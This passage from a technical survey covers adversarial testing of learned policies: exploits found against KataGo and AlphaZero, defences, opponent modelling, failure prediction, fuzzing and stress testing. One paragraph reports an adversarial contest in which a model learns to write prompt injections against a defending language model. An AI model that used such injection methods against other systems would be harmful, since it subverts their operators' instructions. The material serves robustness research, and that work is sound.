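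KataGo normally runs a tree search of its own before each move, which complicates the prediction. Wang and colleagues describe four ways to fill its turns:

| Variant | Source of KataGo's replies | Cost of simulating KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | KataGo's network, without search | One network query per turn |
| Averaged sampling | The same network, averaged over rotations and reflections of the board | Up to 8 times as much |
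| Recursive | KataGo's full tree search, rerun at each of its turns | Multiplied by KataGo's number of simulations |
| Learned model (proposed, not tested) | A separate network trained to predict KataGo | As for sampling, plus the training |

The sampling variant was the standard choice. It predicts perfectly how KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo with search.

The searching agent learned by playing against a frozen KataGo. It trained only on its own turns, because it was meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the full-strength program, so Wang and colleagues first had it play early versions of KataGo. It moved on to a later version when it won more than half its games, and eventually faced the latest network with increasing amounts of search. In the stages with search, it had to win 75% of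 games to advance. The longest such curriculum had 28 stages and ended at 131,072 simulations a move.

The first attack won 99.9% of games against the latest KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker claims one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board. KataGo passes too early, and the attacker then passes to end the game. Under the computer rules, KataGo gets no points for territory that still contains the attacker's stray stones. Human players would agree to remove those stones and give KataGo the win, but KataGo had trained under the computer rules.

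This attack also shows how much an accurate agent model helps. The attacker had trained only against KataGo without search. When KataGo ran 8 simulations a move, the same attacker network won 88% of games if it simulated KataGo's search inside its own tree, and 15% if it sampled from KataGo's network alone. Simulating the search recursively multiplies the attacker's computation by KataGo's number of simulations, so it is practical at 8 simulations but infeasible at 4,096.

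Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass while its moves still mattered. The passing attack lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained a new attacker against this version, and the attacker found a very different weakness.

| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
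| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only a few hundred simulations, KataGo is stronger than any human. The attacker lures it into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The network usually estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

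This second attack took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. An earlier checkpoint had used only 7.6% as much compute as KataGo and already won 94% of games at 4,096 simulations. Most of the attack's compute went to running KataGo's search in the training games, since the attacker played less than 2% as many games as KataGo had in its own training.

Simulating KataGo's search no longer helped this attacker, at least up to 128 simulations a move. A likely reason is that KataGo's network misjudges the rings so badly that a moderate amount of search doesn't correct it, so a model without search still predicts its mistakes. How accurate the agent model needs to be therefore depends on the weakness. Unlike the ring attack, the passing trick required a close prediction of what KataGo would do after searching.

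The weakness was also simple enough for a person to learn. One member of the team, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games. The attacker itself won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, while its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo.

For the untested fourth variant, Wang and colleagues suggest starting from a copy of KataGo's network and training it further on games against the attacker. This would require access to KataGo's weights. A predictor trained from random weights would not need that access, but they expect it to need more than the tens of millions of steps that *Imitating Opponent to Win* used to imitate simulated robots.

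### Defending the Go program

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations a move, using a slightly different ring.

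In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences with the same attack method. The first was the KataGo developers' own defence, after more training. The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, and each new defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging groups of stones that fails on large rings.

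| Defence | New attack | Target's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a further round of attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
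| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, predicting that it can take one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions then forbids the recapture. To find this weakness, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the attacker that had not yet specialised in rings. Training it took 6% of the computation used to train the target.

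Each defender in the nine-round procedure quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning over 95% of games at 256 simulations. It then lost to rings of a slightly different shape, though people can hardly tell these variations apart and find them all equally easy to handle. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's computation to win at 512 simulations, but it made almost no progress at 4,096, so the defence did increase the computation needed for an attack.

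The vision transformer had learned Go entirely from its own games and still had the weakness, so the convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because an agent that only plays opponents with the same weakness gets no training signal to correct it.

Defending against any single known attack took little computation, but producing enough different attacks was difficult. The attack phases of the nine-round procedure took 18 times as much computation as the defence phases. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend faster attack methods that find a wider variety of weaknesses.

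*GPT-Red* (2026) reports better results from a similar contest between language models. The attacker writes prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that the defending model reads. It gets no reward for an invalid attack. As the two trained against each other, the defender's resistance to separate test attacks rose fairly steadily. The attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the ring attackers had, but training them against several defenders at once made their attacks more varied. This is a reason for a searching agent to practise on several versions of a target, even when only one matters.

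### Poker, chess and the first win

Timbers and colleagues had already built a similar search, which samples the target's replies from the target's own policy. Their poker results show how much a search's success depends on how it models the opponent. They compared their search with local best response, an older poker method that looks only a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will call every bet. The table gives the share of the possible gain that each method found in two-player Texas hold'em.

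| Target | Search with the target's policy | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response did better where its assumption happened to be exactly right, and much worse elsewhere. It also looks less far ahead, which probably contributed to its loss in the second row. The learned search was also slow. In Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds to approximate a best response, while computing one exactly takes 30 microseconds.

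In the first version of their study, Timbers and colleagues also trained a searching agent to play chess against their own copies of AlphaZero. It learned to beat a copy taken after 50,000 training batches, but never one taken after 100,000 or more. They believe it couldn't find a first win and so had nothing to learn from. This is the same problem as in the combination lock, and it arose even though the agent could query the target's network. A good agent model helps the search evaluate lines of play, but doesn't guarantee that it will reach a winning one. The KataGo curriculum avoided this problem by letting the attacker get its first wins against weaker versions.

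In Go, the same method found an exploit at every level of target search tested, though it took longer when the target searched more. According to Wang and colleagues, the final version of the study reports win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 simulations a move. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 simulations plays somewhere between the level of a top-300 professional and slightly above the best humans.

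The exploit in the first version of the study also depended on how the game was scored. The searching agent steered the game to a nearly full board where AlphaZero's network predicted a certain win. AlphaZero then passed and lost, because the scoring program counted dead stones that people would have removed. A developer may consider this a quirk of the rules rather than a real weakness. In that case, the KataGo study suggests patching the quirk and searching again.

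### Planning from the opponent's side

The rules were known in all these games. MBOM, the agent in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* by Yu, Jiang and colleagues, learns them too. It first plays against a range of opponents and uses the records to train an environment model and a basic opponent model.

It then uses the environment model to work out what the opponent ought to do. For each action $b_t$ open to the opponent, it simulates random sequences of the opponent's next $k$ actions, while the agent follows its own policy. It selects

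$$b_t^* = \arg\max_{b_t}\ \max_{b_{t+1},\dots,b_{t+k}}\ \sum_{j=0}^{k} \gamma^j r^o_{t+j}$$

where $r^o$ is the opponent's reward. Further training on these selected actions turns the basic opponent model into a model of an opponent that has adapted to the agent. Repeating the process produces opponents that have adapted further. MBOM weights all these models by how well they match the opponent's recent moves, using Bayes' rule, and gives the combined prediction to the agent's policy. A larger $k$ looks further ahead, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially and errors in the environment model accumulate.

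In one test, the agent played goalkeeper in a football duel. The table shows its win rate (%) against three kinds of shooter.

| Agent | Fixed shooter | Shooter that keeps learning | Shooter that learns and predicts the goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, without an opponent model | 40.6 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| Basic opponent model only | 59.4 | 48.8 | 55.7 |
| Full MBOM | 59.5 | 51.3 | 64.2 |
| Policy given the shooter's true actions | 59.8 | 52.0 | 67.5 |

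Against a fixed shooter, the basic model provided all of the benefit, and knowing the shooter's true actions added almost nothing. The imagined adaptations helped only when the shooter was changing. Yu and colleagues also found no benefit from them against fixed opponents in a second game, where the basic model scored −1.14 and full MBOM scored −1.19. But knowing the opponent's true actions raised the score in that game to 0.96, so the basic model could still have been much better. When the target is frozen, predicting its actual actions is more useful than reasoning about what it should do.

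### Finding weak spots without planning

Gleave and colleagues showed that an agent can find serious weak spots without a model or search. They trained attackers with PPO, giving a reward only at the end of each game. The attackers needed less than 3% as many training steps as their targets, not counting the steps used to tune the method, which included trying 100 random settings.

This procedure produced the blocker that won by lying on the ground. In sumo, an agent that falls over loses, so the attacker instead learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the attacker. Against two other targets, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents won.

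Overall, the trained attackers did much better than opponents that moved at random or not at all, which means that PPO had found specific weaknesses by trial and error. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to win in sumo or the blocking game, where the untrained opponents won less than 1% of games. They won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts, so some of the targets there were simply fragile.

None of these studies ran a model-free attacker and a planning attacker against the same target, so they don't show how much planning saves. The Connect4 experiment comes closest, but both sides of its main comparison used tree search, so it isolates the benefit of including the target in the tree. For a target like the runner, where PPO works in a small fraction of the target's training time, a developer could reasonably try PPO first.

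### Excluding sabotage

An attacker that minimises the target's reward also maximises its own if the game is zero-sum. In a cooperative game, however, it can minimise the target's reward just by refusing to cooperate, which reveals nothing about the target. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage.

The attacker may use a policy only if it is a best response to at least one policy that a partner might have. Suppose two agents meet in a corridor, and each scores 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can also block the corridor, which makes each of them lose 1 point. If the target always keeps left, an unrestricted attacker blocks the corridor. The condition rules this out, because blocking is never the best response to any partner. Keeping right is allowed, because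 it is the best response to a partner who keeps right. The attacker therefore keeps right, and the target scores 0, which shows that it can't adapt to the other convention.

Checking the condition directly during training would be difficult, so Lauffer and colleagues add another agent, the manipulator. The attacker trains only to maximise its reward with the manipulator as its partner, which keeps its behaviour sensible. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the attacker learns behaviour that will work badly with the target. It does this by calculating how a change in its policy would alter the attacker's next learning step. The attacker also plays some training games with the target, so that it has some experience of the target's behaviour.

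One test used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A target trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the attacker. The target had learned to circle the kitchen clockwise with a partner who did the same, but the attacker went anticlockwise, and they got in each other's way. Going anticlockwise is reasonable if both cooks do it, so the low score shows a real weakness in the target.

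The condition can also make an attack too mild. In a coin-collecting game, a self-play target scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against an attacker under this condition. A second version of the attack, which maximises regret, lowered the target's score to 0.16. Regret is how much worse the target does with the attacker than another agent does in the target's place. The unrestricted attack reduced every target's score to 0 by collecting no coins.

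Regret can be a better guide to a policy's weak spots than low reward, as Tit for Two Tats shows. An attacker that wants to minimise this target's reward defects in every round, which soon holds the target to 1 a round. Lauffer and colleagues' condition allows this attack, because constant defection is a best response to another constant defector. But no policy can earn more than 1 a round against a constant defector, so the result exposes no mistake. An attacker that alternates between defecting and cooperating does expose a weak spot. Tit for Two Tats earns 1.5 a round against it, while a policy of always defecting would earn 2.5, so the target's regret is 1 a round.

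## Predicting the situations in which a policy fails

A policy can fail because of the situation it starts in, even without a clever opponent to lead it into failure. For example, two copies of Tit for Two Tats that start from a history of two defections keep defecting forever. To find such a weak spot, a searching system only has to choose the right starting situation, such as a road, a car park or a robot's initial pose. The target then acts alone until the episode ends in a pass or a failure.

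Each test is therefore a single choice, so the searching system doesn't have to get a sequence of moves right. But failures are rare, and tests take a lot of time and resources. One run in a driving simulator can take tens of seconds, and a run on a real road requires a car and a safety driver. The usual remedy is a surrogate, a learned model that quickly predicts how the target would perform. The searching system scores thousands of starting situations with the surrogate and runs the target only in those where failure seems most likely.

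Most of these surrogates are trained on the target's training records and then stay fixed, so the result of one test does not affect the choice of the next. Tests are chosen only to target predicted failures, not to improve the surrogate's predictions.

### Learning from weaker versions of the target

A tester who picks situations at random needs at least a million episodes to be reasonably confident that a target fails less than once in a million. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows how quickly this becomes impractical. One of its targets, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand after nearly 300,000 training episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random tests would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

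Uesato and colleagues train their predictor on failures by earlier versions of the target, which failed more often, because the target's own failures would provide almost no examples. A neural network learns from the existing training records to predict the outcome, given the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the target's actions. The researchers discard records from the start of training, when the target fails in almost every situation.

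A failure predictor trained on earlier versions of a policy works if those versions failed in the same kinds of situation as the final one. Suppose the final version of a driving policy fails a thousand times less often than the earlier ones but is still most likely to fail on sharp bends. The predictor may get the failure rate badly wrong and still rank the roads correctly, which is enough for a search. If the final version has a new kind of failure, the predictor cannot learn it from the earlier versions.

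For each test, the search draws 1,000 random situations (10,000 for the humanoid), runs the target on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the target fails. The table shows how many episodes were needed to find a failure (median over five targets).

| Search | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Situations that caused failures in training | No help | 10,000 |
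| Highest predicted risk | 5 | 33 |

The median speed-up was 198 times for driving and 3,100 times for the humanoid. In computing time, the search took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours for driving, and 6 minutes instead of 77 hours for the humanoid. Including the predictor's training time reduces these speed-ups to 27 and 61 times. Drawing ten times as many candidates for each humanoid test cut the median from 33 episodes to 11, so the predictor's most extreme scores were reliable.

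### Estimating how often the target fails

A search that concentrates on dangerous situations gives a distorted picture of the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects the distortion by giving less weight to failures in situations that the search chose too often. If situation $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in normal use and the tester chooses it with probability $q(x)$, the estimate from $n$ tests is

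$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, C_t$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if test $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1% of roads have a hairpin bend. The car crashes on 20% of these roads and on 0.002% of the others, so its true failure rate is 0.202%. A tester runs 1,000 tests and puts half of them on hairpin roads. A crash on a hairpin road has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a crash on any other road has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The tests will typically produce about 100 crashes on hairpin roads and none elsewhere, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%. Random testing would need about 27 times as many tests for the same precision.

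The estimate is unbiased (correct on average) even if the predictor is poor, as long as every situation in which the target can fail has some chance of being selected. But a poor predictor makes the estimate vary widely from one set of tests to the next. In the example, about one in a hundred sets of 1,000 tests includes a crash on an ordinary road, and that crash nearly doubles the estimate.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate is most precise when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure in situation $x$. In the example, this gives almost exactly the half-and-half split. Without the square root, 99% of the tests would be on hairpins, a crash anywhere else would have a weight of about 100, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from random testing.

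They measured how many tests each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true value. For driving, the weighted method needed 750 tests, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000, compared with 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every way the target fails.

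The estimates also help a developer choose which version to deploy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid from different stages of its training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 had never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing between them. Using the weighted estimates, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version would have been a poor default.

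That unevenness can also hurt the predictor. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried the method on a simulated car that learns to brake for an obstacle. They report that the predictor's quality varied a lot with the course of training, because when a policy improves unevenly, its earlier failures are weak evidence about its final version. They added a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped distributions), fitted to past failures, to generate similar situations. The table gives the average number of episodes per failure, over 100 failures.

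| Search | Only the car's speed varies | Speed and a slippery patch vary |
|---|---|---|
| Random situations | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Failure predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Gaussian mixture | 3,991 | 4 |
| Predictor and mixture in turn | 3 | 5 |

In the last row, the mixture also learned from each failure that the predictor found during testing, an exception to the rule that the model stays fixed. Alternating between models protected the search against whichever one was bad at the task. It is less clear that updating helped, since the mixture did just as well without it on the harder task. A generator that learns from its successes also tends to produce similar cases, and these counts don't distinguish new kinds of failure from near-repeats.

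### INDAGO: searching for the worst starting situation

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents INDAGO, a tool that searches for situations in which an agent fails. It describes each starting situation with a configuration, which is a list of numbers. In the parking task, the 24 numbers give the target space, the car's position and heading, and which spaces are occupied. A small neural network, the surrogate, learns from the agent's training log to predict pass or fail from the configuration alone. Picking the riskiest of 1,000 random configurations works only if at least one of them makes the agent fail, so INDAGO alters configurations to increase the predicted risk of failure.

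INDAGO then searches by hill climbing, which makes small changes to one configuration and keeps the best, or with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines a population of configurations. The most successful versions start from configurations that caused failures in training. They also use the network's gradient to find the number, such as the car's heading, whose change would raise the predicted risk most, and then change it.

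The classifiers were weak. For parking, only 24% of the configurations the classifier labelled as failures were failures in the log, and it caught 17% of all failures. For driving, the figures were 25% and 12%. Biagiola and Tonella chose classifiers with fewer false alarms over ones that caught more failures, since a search needs only rough guidance. Each method then proposed 100 configurations, and the table gives the average number that made the target fail.

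| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Riskiest of many random configurations | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying failures from training | 31 | 1 | 13 |

The second row is Uesato and colleagues' search. The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but hill climbing found more varied ones, so Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing. For parking, replaying the old failures beat every other method. The replayed failures and the ones INDAGO found mostly fell into different groups, so Biagiola and Tonella advise developers to use both methods.

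When training leaves very few failures, a pass-or-fail label carries little information. For this case, Biagiola and Tonella trained the surrogate to predict how close an episode came to failure, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. In a second experiment with easier training, this raised the number of failures found from 3 to 12 for the humanoid and from 3 to 10 for driving. It made no difference for parking, where they used episode length as the measure. A long episode may only mean that the car started far from its space.

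They also checked that the failed configurations were solvable. After some extra training on these configurations, every target learned to handle them. The failures were therefore weak spots in the sense used here, situations where the policy does much worse than it could.

### DreamTest: imagining the whole episode

INDAGO's classifier goes directly from a configuration to a verdict and ignores everything that happened in between, although the training log records it. DreamTest, which Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *DREAMTEST*, learns from every step of the log. It trains a world model, which here combines an environment model with a behaviour clone of the target. To score a new configuration, DreamTest plays out imagined episodes, or rollouts, without running either the simulator or the real target:

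1. A network turns the configuration $c$ into an initial memory, and the model draws a random vector to go with it. The random vector lets the same configuration lead to different episodes.
2. The clone predicts the target's next action from the memory and the random vector.
3. The model updates its memory using that action and the configuration, then draws a new random vector. Feeding in the configuration at every step keeps the shape of the road available when the imagined car reaches a bend.
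4. One output gives the probability $\hat d_t$ that the episode ends at this step, and another gives a failure prediction $\hat y_t$.

DreamTest repeats the last three steps until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit. It does this $K$ times and computes the score

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\left[\hat d_{k,t}\prod_{i<t}\big(1-\hat d_{k,i}\big)\right]\hat y_{k,t}.$$

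The bracketed term is the chance that rollout $k$ ends at step $t$. It equals the chance of ending there times the chance of not having ended earlier. Any probability left over when a rollout stops goes to its last step.

Suppose an imagined drive has three steps. If the drive reaches them, its chances of ending there are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and the failure predictions are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The drive then ends at the three steps with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. Weighting the failure predictions by these probabilities gives a score of 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.045 = 0.47. Using the highest failure prediction would give 0.9, and using the last would give 0.1. The weighting matters because the failure output is trained only on the final steps of logged episodes, so its value is unreliable at steps where the episode is unlikely to end.

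Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on parking, humanoid and driving tasks similar to INDAGO's. Each method proposed 50 configurations, and they counted a failure as new only if its configuration didn't match that of a failure in the training log. They combined each surrogate with up to three searches: hill climbing, a genetic algorithm, and ranking, which takes the highest-scoring configurations from a pool of 3,000. The table shows the best combination for each task, with scores averaged over ten separately trained models.

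| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Best of random testing and fuzzing | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

DreamTest's lead over the best competing method is statistically significant for parking (p = 0.019) and driving (p = 0.005), but not for the humanoid (p = 0.10). With a single world model instead of ten, its best results fell to 10.2, 12.7 and 7.7.

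The random-testing figure for driving looks too low. When Xu and colleagues re-ran roads from the training log, the final target failed on 12.8% of them, and at that rate 50 random roads would produce about six failures. The roads in the random test were apparently easier than the logged ones. This difference may have contributed to DreamTest's 17-fold lead over random testing, but it doesn't affect DreamTest's lead over the other surrogates.

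### What the imagined episodes contribute

To find out which parts of DreamTest matter, Xu and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. The table shows how well each version ranks failures above passes, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the same as the failure rate.

| Version | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
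| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| Rollouts of half the length | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| Rollouts of one step | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.111 |
| No rollout, classifier on the model's encoding of the configuration | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| Highest failure prediction instead of the weighted score | 0.039 | 0.191 | 0.217 |
| One rollout instead of several | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Random ranking | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.115 |

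Every change lowered the score significantly except removing the rollout on the humanoid task. The humanoid's configuration is its initial pose and velocity, which may largely determine whether it falls. On the driving task, where a crash depends on how the car arrives at a bend, removing the rollout cut the score by more than half. This is good evidence that the imagined rollout itself helps, since the version without it had learned from the same step-by-step records.

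The rollouts are only roughly accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the accuracy of the clone's actions was 0.82 for parking, 0.79 for the humanoid and 0.64 for driving, where the target steers from camera images. After 30 steps, the imagined states for the humanoid and driving were only about 10% closer to the truth than the average training episode was. Some imagined cars kept going past the point where the real car crashed. DreamTest can still work with these errors because it uses the score only to rank configurations and checks each one it proposes with a real run. A developer normally has the target's real policy, and using it instead of the clone would remove one source of error. Xu and colleagues list this as future work.

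DreamTest also ranked failures best on average in five sets of unfamiliar configurations, such as roads with more bends than usual. Its lead was small and not significant for parking spaces absent from its training data (0.067 against 0.058).

The extra accuracy takes more computing time. One world model took 20 minutes to an hour to train, and the best results required ten models. Ranking 3,000 configurations then took about 30 seconds, so the method is worthwhile when each real run is slow or expensive.

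### Stale labels and repeated failures

A training log records how the target performed at the time, and the target may have improved since. Xu and colleagues re-ran most of the logged configurations with the final target. The outcome changed for 2.0% of them in parking, 7.9% for the humanoid and 10.0% in driving. These percentages are low because most configurations are passes. Roughly 60% of the recorded failures in parking and for the humanoid had become passes, and nearly 40% of those in driving. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a target can pass on one run and fail on another from the same start. With the corrected labels, DreamTest still ranked failures best on all three tasks, though its lead for the humanoid was again not significant.

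Searches that start from old failures can also return those same failures. On the driving task, DreamTest with the genetic algorithm found 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log. The other 3.8 were new, and they covered an average of 1.1 groups when failures were grouped by how the car left the road. Ranking found 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest was too accurate for this search because it scored roads near a known crash so consistently high that the genetic algorithm never left the area, while the noisier scores of weaker surrogates let it move away.

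This casts doubt on INDAGO's count of 42 driving failures, which came from the same kind of search and included any replays. Even the stricter count is generous, because it treats a configuration as new if a single number differs in the fourth decimal place. The number of groups also matters to a developer who wants separate faults to fix.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing, a standard way to test software, makes random changes to inputs and keeps the promising ones. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) adapts it to policies. The fuzzer keeps a pool of starting situations and more often selects those where a small change greatly affects the target's reward. It randomly changes the selected situation, runs the target, and adds the new situation to the pool if the target's reward fell or the episode passed through unfamiliar states. It estimates familiarity with two Gaussian mixture models, which it updates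 during testing. Keeping situations that lead to unfamiliar states works somewhat like a curiosity bonus, which the surrogates above lack.

The familiarity check turned out not to help. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) found serious bugs in the original code, including one that filled the pool with the final states of old episodes instead of their starting situations. They rewrote the fuzzer and ran 5,000 tests with it on each of seven tasks. It found more failures than random testing on six of them. But a version without the familiarity check found at least as many failures on every task, and 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. On most tasks, the check also took longer than running the tests.

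A fuzzer learns where to look only by running the target policy. Mazouni and colleagues used 1,000 of their 5,000 tests to fill the pool, so DreamTest's comparison, which allowed only 50 tests, gave fuzzing little chance. The comparison shows that a surrogate is much better when tests are scarce. With a fast simulator and thousands of tests, fuzzing without the familiarity check is simple and needs no training log.

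### Steering the simulator towards likely failures

Some failures depend on what happens during a run, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. Adaptive stress testing searches for these by returning to step-by-step control. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which a reinforcement learning agent chooses the next disturbance, the simulator applies it and lets the target respond, and the agent then learns how likely the disturbance was and whether the target failed.

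The likelihood matters because a powerful enough disturbance can defeat almost any target. If an oncoming car swerves across the road at the last moment, even a perfect driver will crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Their searching agent receives the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

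where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ measures how far the episode was from failure, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. A crash that takes three disturbances with a probability of 0.2 each has a total probability of 0.008, so the agent prefers it to a crash that takes one disturbance with a probability of 0.001. The term $-d$ rewards near misses, which gives the search the partial progress that a combination lock lacks.

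Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They could not access the software's internal state, so they used the search to choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same state, and tree search can then branch from there.

In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found a near mid-air collision in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the first pilot responded, so the instruction to climb sent that pilot towards the other aircraft. Other cases were less plausible, such as those in which pilots first did the opposite of the system's instructions. The encounters began on courses likely to bring the aircraft close together, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In the other 82 encounters,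 a near collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

Each encounter took 2,000 simulated runs, with no surrogate to reduce the number. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures in less time. Adaptive stress testing still needs a simulator that takes little compute to run, whereas DreamTest suits a target that takes a lot of compute to run and has a detailed training log.

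Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with the older system it was due to replace. They rewarded the search for finding collisions that happened only with the new system. Like the regret measure used against cooperative targets, this excludes situations that no system could survive, and shows developers what an upgrade has made worse.

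## When the model is wrong

Adaptive stress testing runs the real target at every step, so any failure it reports did happen in the simulator. A search that relies on a learned model may report failures that the real target would not produce, so its results are unconfirmed until someone runs the target. Errors in the model may also cause the search to miss real failures.

### Errors that accumulate

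In a rollout, each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, a 100-step rollout has a 37% chance of being right at every step. At 0.95 per step, a 30-step rollout has a 21% chance.

An early mistake does less damage if later play erases it. Against Tit for Two Tats, a model that miscounts the run of defections is correct again as soon as the searching agent cooperates, because cooperation resets the count. In Go, one wrongly predicted reply leaves a stone in the wrong place for the rest of the game.

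*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested how an error affects later predictions by planting a false fact in a model's description of the current state. The false fact kept affecting later predictions when the model built each one on the one before, but its effect faded in a version that reasoned directly to the later state. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies for accumulated error and concludes that they help but none eliminates it.

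Real model errors cluster in unfamiliar situations instead of occurring independently, so a model can be right for hundreds of steps of ordinary play and wrong at almost every step of an unusual plan.

### A bound on the error in the return

A searching agent's predictions can go wrong because it misjudges the environment or because it misjudges the target. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts*, separate the two. Their agent starts from a recorded real state and simulates $k$ steps with both models. With a single frozen target, their bound on the gap between the real return $\eta$ and the simulated return $\hat\eta$ becomes

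$$|\eta - \hat\eta| \le 2 r_{\max}\left[k\,\epsilon_E + (k+1)\,\epsilon_T + \gamma^{k+1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)\epsilon_S\right]$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Each $\epsilon$ is a distance between two sets of probabilities, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. $\epsilon_E$ is the error of the environment model and $\epsilon_T$ the error of the agent model. $\epsilon_S$ measures how far the searching agent's policy has moved from the one that collected the data.

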